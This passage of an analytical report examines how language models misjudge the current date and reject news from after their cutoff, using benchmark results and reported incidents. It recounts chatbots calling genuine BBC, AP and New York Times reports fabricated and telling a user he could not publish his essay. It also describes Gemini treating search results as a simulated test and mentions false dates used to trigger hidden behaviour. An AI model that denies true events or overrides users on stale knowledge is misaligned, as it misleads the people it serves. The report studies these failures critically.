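| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
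| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Four of the five models that always or nearly always stated the right year used the matching tense less than a third of the time. But the largest Qwen model got the tense right for over half of the targets, many of them decades or even centuries from its cutoff. This suggests that prompting can change tense at least sometimes. Model size alone does not explain the result, since the 9B model scored 1% and the 2B model 36%.

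Changing the model worked better, though never for both the stated year and the associative current year at once. Post-training on data shifted to earlier years left the tense switch at 2020, whether the target was 1988 or 2017. Shifting the data forward had more effect. A target of 2041 moved the switch to 2040 and a target of 2058 moved it to 2050, but with a shift of 200 years it stayed at 2022. The researchers also edited the models' weights directly. Editing the link between years and tenses brought the associative current year within six years of all eight targets, but the stated year was still 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year moved it to every target but left the tense switch between 2020 and 2023.

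A model can therefore give today's date correctly and still write about last month as the future. On 6 December 2026, for example, it might confirm the date and then write that the US midterm elections in November will decide who controls Congress. The study makes this mistake plausible but doesn't measure how often it happens. The researchers tested models of up to 27 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones, and their headline figures come from the opening "In [year] there" instead of full answers. They also measured only whole years, so a model that treats 2026 correctly might still misplace a month within it. However, some commercial models have kept giving an old year when users corrected them.

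### Estimating the date without a calendar

A model with no date in its prompt can still do better than repeating its cutoff year. The date of any conversation is

today = cutoff + time from cutoff to release + time in service so far

If a developer releases a model five months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the next 12 months, their conversations with it take place between 5 and 17 months after the cutoff, and 11 months after it on average.

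Let L be the months from cutoff to release and S the months in service. If an event takes place on schedule, t months after the cutoff, the probability that it has already happened is

- 1, if t is no more than L
- (L + S − t) / S, if t is between L and L + S
- 0, if t is L + S or more

Suppose a model is released five months after its cutoff (L = 5) and stays in service for 12 months (S = 12). An event due four months after the cutoff has certainly happened by the time anyone uses the model. An event due at 11 months has happened with probability (17 − 11) / 12, or one half. An event due at 20 months has not happened, because the model goes out of service at 17 months.

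The one-half figure expresses epistemic uncertainty. The person asking knows the date, and access to a calendar would resolve the uncertainty for the model. Without the date, the model cannot determine whether the event has already happened since its cutoff or its outcome is still open.

These figures are upper limits for events that might be delayed. If a company keeps to its announced launch dates 80% of the time, the probability that a launch due at 11 months has already happened on schedule is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Late launches would add a little to that.

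### What developers' dates imply

The assumed figures are close to those of two real models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a launch date of 8 September 2026 on Amazon's cloud service, which will offer the model for at least a year. Both models reached users a little over four months after their cutoffs.

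The gap between cutoff and release was half as long for Claude Fable 5.1, whose training text runs to June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of 1 September 2026, with retirement no earlier than 1 September 2027. At the longer end, Pęzik and colleagues list a gap of over eight months for Cohere's Command A, from July 2024 to March 2025.

Time in service also varies. Claude 3 Opus had a cutoff of August 2023 and came out on 4 March 2024. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists its retirement date as 5 January 2026, so its last users were using it 28 months after the cutoff.

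The table below applies the formula to these dates. If a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the count starts from the end of that month. For the three models from 2026, the end of service is taken to be the earliest date the companies allow.

| Model | Months from cutoff to release | Months from cutoff to end of service | Event due at 4 months has happened | Event due at 11 months | Event due at 20 months |
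|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5 | 17 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 14 | 83% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.3 | 16.3 | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 16.3 | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.1 | 28.2 | 100% | 78% | 37% |

The zeros in the last column are the least reliable figures. If Anthropic had assumed that Claude 3 Opus would be in service for only one year, it would have ruled out events that more than a third of the model's users had already seen, assuming use was spread evenly over time. A model that anyone can download has no retirement date.

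If the model in the World Cup example, which has a June 2026 cutoff, follows the same schedule as Fable 5.1, it can now estimate which events have already happened. The final on 19 July 2026 took place six weeks before the model's release, so it is over in every conversation the model has with the public. The solar eclipse on 2 August 2027 falls in the last month of the guaranteed year, so there is about an 8% chance that it has happened. The 2030 final is almost certainly still to come.

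The same reasoning applies to the question "What year is it?" Fable 5.1's guaranteed service covers four months of 2026 and eight of 2027. If use is spread evenly over those months, the best single answer is 2027, with a probability of two-thirds, although 2026 is the latest year in the training text.

But use is probably not spread evenly over the 12 months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, and many people move to a new model quickly. On 8 October 2026, Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, routing all requests for the older model to the newer one. If use instead falls steadily to zero over the 12 months, the probability that a conversation takes place at least s months after release is ((12 − s) / 12)². In the worked example, the event due at 11 months then has only a 25% chance of having happened. For Fable 5.1, the probability that it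 is already 2027 drops to 44%, and 2026 becomes the better guess. Businesses that build software on a particular model may keep using it until it is retired, which makes later dates more likely.

Models with the same cutoff can also have different gaps between cutoff and release. Anthropic's current models all have a June 2026 cutoff, but Anthropic (2026) gives September as the release month for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and October for Haiku 5.5. A model cannot learn its release date from text written before that date, and what it learned about older models may be a poor guide. The gap was six months for Claude 3 Opus and two months for Fable 5.1.

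### Which cutoff to count from

The calculation also depends on the cutoff, and developers sometimes give more than one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, but the training text continues to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, published in September 2026, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but says the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. The gap between cutoff and release is therefore about six months for some subjects and may be 20 for others.

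The later figure is the right one for estimating today's date. If any of the training text dates from March 2026, it cannot now be 2025. The earlier figure is useful for judging what may be missing from the training data. Gemini 3.8 Flash can treat an event in June 2025 as definitely over, even if its training data contains nothing about the outcome.

A model that has to guess its own cutoff will tend to guess too early, as 17 of 23 models did in the comparison by Pęzik and colleagues, and this makes its estimate of the current date too early as well. Claude Sonnet 4 placed its cutoff nine months before the official one. If the model in the worked example made the same mistake, an event due four months after its true cutoff would seem to be due 13 months after it. The model would give the event a one-in-three chance of having happened, when in fact it is certain. Since the known errors run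 mostly in one direction, a model without a documented cutoff should lean towards a later date than its first guess.

### When the prompt gives a date

A date in the prompt should usually override all of this, but it can be wrong. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* gave models hundreds of false years, and warns that an attacker could set one to trigger hidden behaviour. Developers also make mistakes, as the apparently wrong cutoff in GPT-5.4's system prompt suggests.

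Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such a date:

odds that the date is true = prior odds × p(this date, if prompts are honest) / p(this date, if they are false)

Suppose 99 in 100 prompts that contain a date give the true one, and that true dates fall evenly across a model's 12 months of service. Suppose also that false dates fall evenly across a 60-month period that includes those 12. If a prompt gives a month within the service period, the odds that it is true are 99 × (1/12) / (1/60), or 495 to 1. A model that has estimated a 50% chance that an event is over should drop that estimate and go by the date.

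A more surprising date deserves more doubt. Suppose the date falls in a month three years after release, when only one in 2,000 honest conversations takes place. The odds are then 99 × (1/2,000) / (1/60), or about 3 to 1 in favour of the date being true. These inputs are invented, and a model that spends much of its time in tests would need a lower starting figure than 99 in 100. Even so, surprise at how much time has passed is weak grounds for rejecting a date.

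If the prompt gives a date before the model's cutoff, that date is false. For example, a model that can describe the 2022 World Cup final is not running in 2019, even if the prompt gives that year. The developer may still want answers written as if it were 2019, and the model can write them without concluding that it is 2019.

A date in a system prompt can also become outdated. If a developer writes "Today is 1 September 2026" and forgets to update it, every later conversation will include that same date. Later dates elsewhere in the conversation can reveal the error. If the user pastes in an email from November 2026, it is at least November 2026.

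## Why do models deny events that have already happened?

Several models have treated evidence of a later date as a mistake or a forgery when users showed it to them. They make the same error about news, treating events that happened after their training cutoff as if they never happened, were still to come, or had been made up.

### Arguments about the date

In April 2025 a user of Google's developer forum noticed that Gemini 2.5, while checking a script's output, had described 2025 as far in the future and attributed the date to an error in the computer's clock. The user told the model that it was 3 April 2025 and posted its reasoning in the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). The reasoning listed a typo, a sincere mistake, a test and a wrongly set clock on the user's machine as possible explanations, but not that the model's own idea of the date was a year old. The model's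 reply cited a non-existent "internal system clock".

Someone else in the thread said they lost time troubleshooting a Windows network because the model kept insisting that the date was wrong. Another user eventually persuaded Gemini of a different story, that it was April 2024 and the user was sending information back from 2025.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had similar trouble that May. Futurism reported that one answer to users who asked whether it was 2025 was "No, it is not 2025", and Search Engine Land (2025) showed another answer, that it both was and was not 2025. Google corrected the feature, but TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the fix worked only most of the time. Google did not say what had gone wrong. These summaries draw on web pages, so an old page could have caused the error as easily as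 an old model.

The best-known case involves Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. According to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished, the model's training text ended in 2024, and it accused Karpathy of trying to trick it about the year. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy realised he had left the search tool off. Once he switched it on, Gemini confirmed the headlines and replied, "My internal clock was wrong."

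### Arguments about the news

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, Brian Barrett of *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. Marcus quotes their replies in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and explained how sensational headlines and social media might have confused the user. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and suggested that claims to the contrary came from misinformation. But information from late 2025 could not rule out a raid in January 2026. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

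In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (2026), Brian Earp describes reading in the *New York Times* that the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and asking ChatGPT 5.2 why she had won. It replied that she "did not receive the Nobel Peace Prize" and had won the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024. She had won both. When Earp pasted in the newspaper's sentence, ChatGPT called it "factually wrong", suggested that the *Times* had mixed up the two prizes, and recommended a correction.

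ChatGPT was still denying Maduro's capture in April. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long exchange in which the blogger pasted in reports from the BBC and the Associated Press. ChatGPT judged both fabricated. Its evidence against the BBC article included missing spaces in the byline and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT", both of which one would expect in text copied from a web page.

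The same post reprints an account by Abe Gurko, who was using ChatGPT to edit an essay that mentioned Zohran Mamdani, mayor of New York since 1 January 2026. ChatGPT told him the mayor was Eric Adams and conceded only after a long argument. When Gurko pasted in a revised version of his essay about the episode, it told him again that Adams was mayor and that he could not publish the piece.

### From "I have no memory of it" to "it did not happen"

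In the April exchange, ChatGPT defended its denial by arguing that the capture of a head of state "would leave a massive, undeniable trail across global reporting", and that it could find no such trail. A model's stated argument may not be what produced its answer, but this one is worth checking because people reason the same way and are often right. If someone who reads the news every day has never heard of a war between France and Spain, there almost certainly isn't one. The inference fails for someone who stopped reading the news a year ago.

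Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Start with the odds that an event happened, then multiply by two ratios:

odds = prior odds × p(no memory, if it happened) / p(no memory, if it did not) × p(report, if it happened) / p(report, if it did not)

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99, a 1% chance, and the model never "remembers" events that did not happen, so the bottom of the first fraction is 1. If the event predates the cutoff and the model would remember it 95% of the time, the top is 0.05, and having no memory of the event lowers the odds to 1 to 1,980. If the event came after the cutoff, the model could not remember it either way, so the first fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

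The user then pastes in a report that is 1,000 times more likely to exist if the event is real than if it isn't. The odds that the event is real become 1,000 to 1,980 in the first case, a probability of about 34%, and 1,000 to 99 in the second, about 91%.

| When the event would have happened | Chance the model would remember it | Odds given no memory | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
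| Well before the cutoff, enormous news | 99.9% | 1 to 99,000 | 1% |
| Well before the cutoff, ordinary news | 95% | 1 to 1,980 | 34% |
| Shortly before the cutoff, thinly covered so far | 30% | 1 to 141 | 88% |
| After the cutoff | 0% | 1 to 99 | 91% |

The top row helps explain why the denials can be so emphatic. The bigger an event, the more likely it is to appear in a model's training data, so the absence of a major event seems like strong evidence that it didn't happen. This reasoning is sound for events in 2015, but not for events after the cutoff, because the training data would include neither a president's capture nor a local council vote.

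If a model treats the last month its training data covers well as the present, it rules out the possibility that events have happened since then. Any news then looks like something that should already be in its training data.

A model can avoid most of this error without access to the date. Suppose it puts the chance that the reported event came before its cutoff at 90%. The chance of having no memory of a real event is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 14.5%, and after the report the probability that the event is real is 59%. If the event is equally likely to have come before or after the cutoff, that probability is 84%. Gemini 2.5's list of four explanations did not include the possibility that the event came after its cutoff.

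As a last attempt, the blogger pasted in President Trump's entire State of the Union address from February 2026, which described the raid. ChatGPT objected that the speech contained too many momentous events, including a NATO agreement to spend 5% of GDP on defence and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. But any accurate account of the year after a cutoff will contain several events that nobody expected, so the surprises were also a sign of how much time had passed. The objection would be fair for a document supposedly written near the cutoff.

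### True news that resembles a known falsehood

Models can also misjudge the second fraction in the calculation, the weight of the report. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares two versions of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app. The version for Claude 4.6 stated that "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States" and that he was inaugurated on 20 January 2025.

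Willison's explanation is that the model had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. The true news that he was president resembled this falsehood and came after the model's cutoff, so the model denied it unless the prompt stated it.

False reports that Trump had won were common after 2020, so another report that he won looks like weak evidence. If the report in the worked example were only ten times as likely when the event is real as when it isn't, the probability for a post-cutoff event would be 9% instead of 91%. The dates should prevent this confusion, since a claim about who won in 2020 has no bearing on who took office in 2025, but a model that has lost track of the year will have more trouble separating the two claims.

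Something similar may have happened with Machado. A real prize that people sometimes call Europe's Nobel gave ChatGPT a ready explanation for how a newspaper could have made a mistake.

Anthropic removed the line about the president from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026 and has a reliable cutoff of January 2026. Such a line works for a fact that the developer can foresee many users raising. A prompt would not have helped with Machado's prize unless someone had thought to mention it there.

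### How often models reject true news

People tend to publish the conversations that go wrong, so these cases don't show how common the error is. The closest thing to a measurement is in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which studies whether invented news can mislead AI forecasting systems. Zhang and Stadie assembled 195 sets of five passages, each with one invented article among genuine news from 2026. They showed each passage separately to four models, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

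| Model | Invented articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |

Together, the four models labelled 98% of the invented articles and 46% of the genuine passages "fabricated". In these sets, where a fifth of the passages were invented, those rates mean that about two-thirds of the flagged passages would be genuine. The share would be higher in ordinary news, where far less than a fifth is invented.

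The researchers had also asked the models about roughly 20 dated events from 2026 without giving them any articles, and every model answered "unknown" each time. Yet the same models called many reports of recent events fake. The wording probably matters, because asking whether something is fabricated invites suspicion. Models may call fewer reports fake when a user simply mentions the news.

When told that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one in 94% of the sets, compared with 20% for guessing. They could identify the most suspicious passage, but they labeled passages as fabricated on far too little evidence.

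In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each of 40 true and 240 invented claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff, from 1 (not believable) to 7. The model answered as various American adults, so its ratings are partly guesses about what such people would think. True claims averaged 4.03 and false ones 3.25. When the researchers counted only the false claims for which the model reported no factual basis, the gap shrank to 0.28 points.

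Telling the models about persuasion techniques that false claims often use, such as appeals to fear or borrowed authority, helped GPT-4o-mini but made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse. Gemini's average rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating for false ones did not fall. Adding a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false reversed this effect, and the gap between true and false claims grew to 1.96 points, more than double the gap with no instructions. Warning a model about misinformation without this reminder may therefore make it reject more true news.

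### When suspicion is reasonable

Users do test models with invented news, and Zhang and Stadie's study shows what happens when a model accepts such news too readily. Adding one invented article to the passages a forecasting system had retrieved reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of such forecasts on prediction-market questions. The models' written reasons included doubts about the invented event in only 4% to 6% of cases. That analysis included three of the four models in the table above. They flagged almost every invented article when asked about authenticity, but relied on the same articles when asked for a forecast.

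In an example from *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a forecaster gave a 15% probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025. After reading five invented articles about shortfalls in Tether's reserves, it raised its estimate to 95%, but Tether did not become insolvent.

False stories also reach chatbots outside experiments. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models had repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it published corrections. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, however, Huo (2026) found that chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did less well.

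Fake images accompanied the real news of Maduro's capture. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that Google's AI tools had produced some of the widely shared pictures, and PolitiFact found signs of AI in videos of crowds celebrating. A chatbot could have correctly called one of those pictures fake but been wrong to conclude that the capture had not happened.

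ChatGPT's objection that all the blogger's evidence came from the blogger was also reasonable. Someone who invents a BBC article can invent an AP one as well, so two pasted articles are not two independent reports. A model with no way to check the story can therefore reasonably answer that it can't confirm it, but that doesn't justify denying the story. ChatGPT went beyond doubt when it told Earp that the *New York Times* was wrong and when it told Gurko who the mayor was. Its only evidence was its training data, which could not have included the events.

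During the April argument, ChatGPT wrote that it should have told the blogger it was not aware of the event and that a recent claim would need checking. In the same reply, it again denied that Maduro was in custody.

### What search changes, and when models reject it

A search tool gives a model evidence that the user did not write. Gemini's own search returned much the same headlines as Karpathy's screenshots, but Gemini needed the search results to rule out that Karpathy was making them up. In the worked example, a second independent and equally strong report raises the probability from 34% to 99.8%, even for a model that wrongly assumes the event predates its cutoff.

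A chatbot that can search the web may still deny a recent event if it doesn't run a search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) points out that the cutoff alone cannot explain ChatGPT's denial of the raid on Venezuela. Two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web when asked the same question and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Because searching is slow and costly, automated systems decide which questions need it. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so might have given it fewer resources. Marcus, who got correct answers within hours, suspected that OpenAI had quickly patched this one problem.

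This can become circular, because startling news most needs a search but can fail to trigger one. The system has no reason to search if it classifies a question as already answered by its training text, and it may classify a question about an event it treats as impossible that way. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 encourages searching. Willison notes a new instruction to use an available tool, such as search, before asking the user for missing information.

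Some models doubt search results too. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from February 2026, quotes reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro produced before answering. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini found pages from 2026 and wrote that they suggested "alternate reality or satire", but then correctly named Pete Hegseth. For another question, it wrote that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested.

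More searching cannot rule out that the search results are simulated. Matching reports from ten independent newspapers are strong evidence against a single hoaxer, but if the whole search engine is simulated, all ten reports come from the same source. The conclusion therefore depends on how likely a simulation was to begin with. Developers do run tests with made-up search results, so a simulation is possible. But every model that stays in service long enough will see dates and news from after its cutoff, so seeing them is poor evidence of a test.

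The post reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer. If a model treats the news as hypothetical and answers accordingly, the user may never notice. The risk is greater when the question is ambiguous. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini interpreted the question in its reasoning as a request for a forecast presented as news, which would turn events that had already happened into predictions.

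One possible remedy is to separate judging a story from looking up evidence about it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, argue that when one model does both, its initial judgement may affect how it interprets the evidence. Their system gives the two jobs to separate checkers and combines the results. It was more accurate than the next-best system on two collections of videos, by 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points, though it also differed from the competing systems in other ways.

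Screening out suspicious articles before the model sees them is riskier. Zhang and Stadie combined such a filter with a second defence, which splits the news archive into parts and takes the median of the forecasts made from each. The two defences stopped attacks that used up to four false articles, but also discarded 39% of the genuine news. Sixteen copies of a real article with one fact changed still got through.

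## Do models abstain differently on missed events and on open outcomes?

A model can reasonably abstain, or withhold a definite answer, both on an event it missed and on an outcome nobody can know yet, for instance by saying "I don't know". Several benchmarks measure how often models abstain in each case. The three newest models with results for both abstained more often on questions nobody can answer than on questions whose answers had changed. But the questions differ in more than timing, and the scoring doesn't check why a model abstained.

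### Where the questions come from

The main source on open outcomes is Known-Unknown Questions, a collection from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked crowd workers to write questions that have no definite answer and to explain why. Three other votes decided whether each question was in the right category. Of the 3,437 questions, 659 are "future unknown" and 437 are "unsolved problem". The researchers matched the set with 3,447 similar answerable questions from existing quiz and reading-comprehension collections.

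In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made "futuristic" questions by changing the dates in ordinary ones. They wrote five pairs of original and changed questions by hand, then had a language model rewrite hundreds of other questions about the past in the same way.

Researchers have mostly studied missed events with stale questions, whose answers have changed over time. Many come from FreshQA, a set of current-affairs questions that Tu Vu and colleagues published in 2023 and whose answers the maintainers keep updating. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the FreshQA answers for 28 October and 18 December 2024, and if an answer had changed, they marked the question as one on which a model should abstain.

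| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Future unknown" (Known-Unknown Questions) | A question about the future that we cannot know the answer to | What will be the top-performing stock in 10 years? |
| "Futuristic" (Deng and colleagues) | The same | Who will be the governor of Texas in 2033? |
| "Stale" (FreshQA questions in AbstentionBench) | A question whose answer has changed since the models' latest cutoff | What is the audience score of the newest season of *The Rings of Power*? |

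AbstentionBench also includes time-related items from CoCoNot, a set of about 1,000 mostly machine-written requests that a model should not simply carry out. It groups these items with the FreshQA questions as "stale".

Its other relevant group, "answer unknown", is broader than open outcomes. It contains the future questions and unsolved problems from Known-Unknown Questions, a small set called Known Unknowns from the benchmark BIG-Bench, and two more parts of CoCoNot. One CoCoNot request asks a text-only model to translate an audio file from Italian. The model should decline, but the request has nothing to do with the future. A high score on this group is therefore only indirect evidence about open outcomes.

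### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets. Their main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed a lack of knowledge, gave caveats or pointed out what made the question unanswerable, even if it also answered part of the question.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses. To check it, the researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to refine the judge's instructions and tested it on the rest. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It missed 17% of the responses that people had labelled abstentions, so a difference of a few points between two categories may come from the judge's errors. The researchers also gave the judge the label showing whether the model should have abstained, and warned it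 that the label might be wrong. This could have biased its verdicts towards the label.

The researchers concluded that models did well on questions with unknown answers and struggled with every other group, including stale questions. On the BIG-Bench set, recall was close to perfect. But the results for Llama 3.1 8B in the paper's appendix don't fit that conclusion.

| Recall for Llama 3.1 8B | Answer unknown | Stale |
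|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 79% | 95% |
| Subset with at most 100 questions per dataset | 83% | 74% |

On the full benchmark, this model abstained more often on stale questions, and the paper describes performance on them as "saturated". It abstained less often on them in the subset. The stale group combines FreshQA and CoCoNot, perhaps in different proportions in the full benchmark and the subset, but the paper doesn't explain the reversal.

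A separate run of the same model on the subset supports the lower figure for stale questions. In Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of AI tests, the model abstained on 76% of the stale FreshQA questions and 91% of the unanswerable BIG-Bench ones. Its recall on Known-Unknown Questions as a whole was 75%, about the same as on FreshQA, but that set includes ambiguous and controversial questions as well as those about the future.

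Models don't always do well on unknown answers either. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) applies AbstentionBench's categories to questions from other collections, none of them stale. Even with a method designed to improve abstention, accuracy was between 64% and 72% on questions with unknown answers, and lower only on questions with missing context.

### Newer models

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from late 2025 on parts of AbstentionBench. Their percentages correspond to 23 unanswerable questions from BIG-Bench and 100 questions from FreshQA, 56 labelled stale and 44 answerable. The table below converts these percentages into counts.

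| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on stale questions | Abstained on answerable FreshQA questions | Correct on answerable FreshQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 of 23 | 41 of 56 | 12 of 44 | 28 of 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 23 | 20 of 56 | 6 of 44 | 31 of 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 19 of 23 | 11 of 56 | 0 of 44 | 36 of 44 |

All three models abstained more often on unanswerable questions than on stale ones. The gap was widest for Gemini 3, which abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions and 20% of the stale ones.

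There seem to be no published comparisons of abstention on missed events and open outcomes for models released in 2026. The pattern may not hold for them, because some newer models abstain often on recent events. GPT-6 Astra did so on the finance questions from Li and colleagues, which did not include open outcomes for comparison.

### Do better-informed models abstain less?

On FreshQA, Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models abstained less on stale questions. The same was true of the three newer models. Gemini 3 was the most accurate and abstained least, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least accurate and abstained most.

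One possible reason is that a model that has learned more facts more often has an outdated answer to give. For example, a model that has learned last season's audience score for *The Rings of Power* may repeat it, which a model that never learned a score can't do.

Differences in willingness to answer could also produce this pattern, even if the models knew the same amount. A model that abstains on an answerable question gets no credit for accuracy, so caution lowers its accuracy and raises its abstention score. If the table counted every abstention as a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28 of the 32 answerable questions it attempted (88%), GPT-5.2 on 31 of 38 (82%) and Gemini 3 on 36 of 44 (82%). On this small sample, the other two models' apparent advantage in accuracy disappears once abstentions are left out. Claude may have attempted only the easier questions, so this doesn't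 show that it knew more.

However, each model abstained on a larger share of the stale FreshQA questions than of the answerable ones, so none was uniformly cautious or bold. The models could abstain more on stale questions without detecting any particular change, because some kinds of answer obviously change often. An audience score, for example, may change every week, while the year a company was founded stays the same.

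### Why future questions might be easier

Questions about the future are often easy to recognize from their wording. All five of the futuristic questions that Deng and colleagues wrote by hand contain the word "will" and a year between 2033 and 3000. The matching answerable questions are all in the past tense and ask about years between 1996 and 2003. A program that abstained whenever it saw "will" would get all ten right without any knowledge of governors, elections or the present date.

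The same program would fail on stale questions. AbstentionBench includes a FreshQA question about who was the most recent incumbent president, in any country, to run for re-election and lose. It looks like an ordinary factual question and has a definite answer at any given time. The phrase "most recent" suggests that the answer may have changed, but people also use it about events from decades ago.

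A future date or verb in a question does not guarantee that a model will abstain. Deng and colleagues asked two small models from 2023, each with 7 billion parameters, to label questions as known or unknown. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of questions labelled unknown that really were. On futuristic questions, Vicuna scored 0.90 on one test set and 0.33 on another, while LLaMA2 scored 0.22 and 0.36 on the same sets. These results show how much a score can depend on the choice of questions. Newer models probably use clues such as dates and verbs more reliably.

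Another explanation is that stale questions have an old answer that models may wrongly repeat, while a question about 2033 has none. Earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues, and others on Vietnam's administrative reform, found that models often give an old answer even when they have learned the new one.

These explanations make different predictions about missed events that do not replace an earlier answer. Consider two questions put to a model with a June 2026 cutoff in December 2026:

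- "Who are the men's football world champions?" The model has learned that Argentina won in 2022, so it has an outdated answer.
- "Who won the men's World Cup final on 19 July 2026?" The model has not learned any answer, though it may still guess.

Neither question contains the word "will". If models answer stale questions because they lack clues about the future, they should attempt both. If models answer them because an old answer is available, they should abstain more often on the second. The date in the second question is a clue, so a fair comparison would also need to vary how clearly each question refers to 2026.

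FreshQA can't answer this question, because AbstentionBench marks a FreshQA question as stale only if a newer answer has replaced an earlier one. The results therefore cover only some of the events that happened after a model's cutoff. Models may do better on missed events for which they have no old answer, and averaging the two kinds of missed event would hide the difference.

Post-training may also affect abstention. The Tülu 3 models, several of which Kirichenko and colleagues tested, were post-trained partly on examples from CoCoNot's training set. A model that has seen many examples of when to abstain may recognise the type of question that calls for it without working out whether the event has happened. Post-training generally made the Tülu models abstain correctly more often, but it also increased unnecessary abstention on questions about recent facts.

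### Any "I don't know" will do

AbstentionBench includes two sample answers in which Qwen 2.5 32B gives suitable reasons for abstaining. Asked which country will host the 2050 Olympics, the model answered that the host had not been determined. For the *Rings of Power* question, it answered that it was last updated in September 2023 and had no internet access, and it suggested checking Rotten Tomatoes.

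Both responses would still have counted as abstentions if the model had swapped the reasons, telling the user to look up the 2050 host online and claiming that the audience score had not been decided yet. For unanswerable questions, the judge is instructed to accept a response that recognises "the answer is unknown or is out of scope of its knowledge", which covers both outcomes nobody knows and facts the model has missed.

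The instructions are more lenient about answers that change over time, and count an approximate answer as an abstention if the model adds a disclaimer about its cutoff. In December 2026, "As of my last update, Argentina are the world champions" would qualify. The statement is accurate about the model's training text, but a user could easily take it for the current answer. A high score on stale questions can therefore come partly from models adding a standard disclaimer to old answers.

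Known-Unknown Questions has a similar problem. Amayuelas and colleagues checked whether a response contained or closely resembled a phrase from a list of expressions of uncertainty. A response that began "It is difficult to predict the future" passed regardless of the explanation that followed. Crowd workers had explained why each question was unanswerable, and the researchers used those explanations in training, but their basic test only separated known questions from unknown ones.

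Developers sometimes discard the reason for abstaining in training as well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how the developers reviewed training questions that depended on current statistics, policies or other changeable facts but gave no clear date, and replaced the target answers with "[IDK]". They kept the original answers and the review results alongside the training data, so they could recover the reason, but the model learned from the same label in each case.

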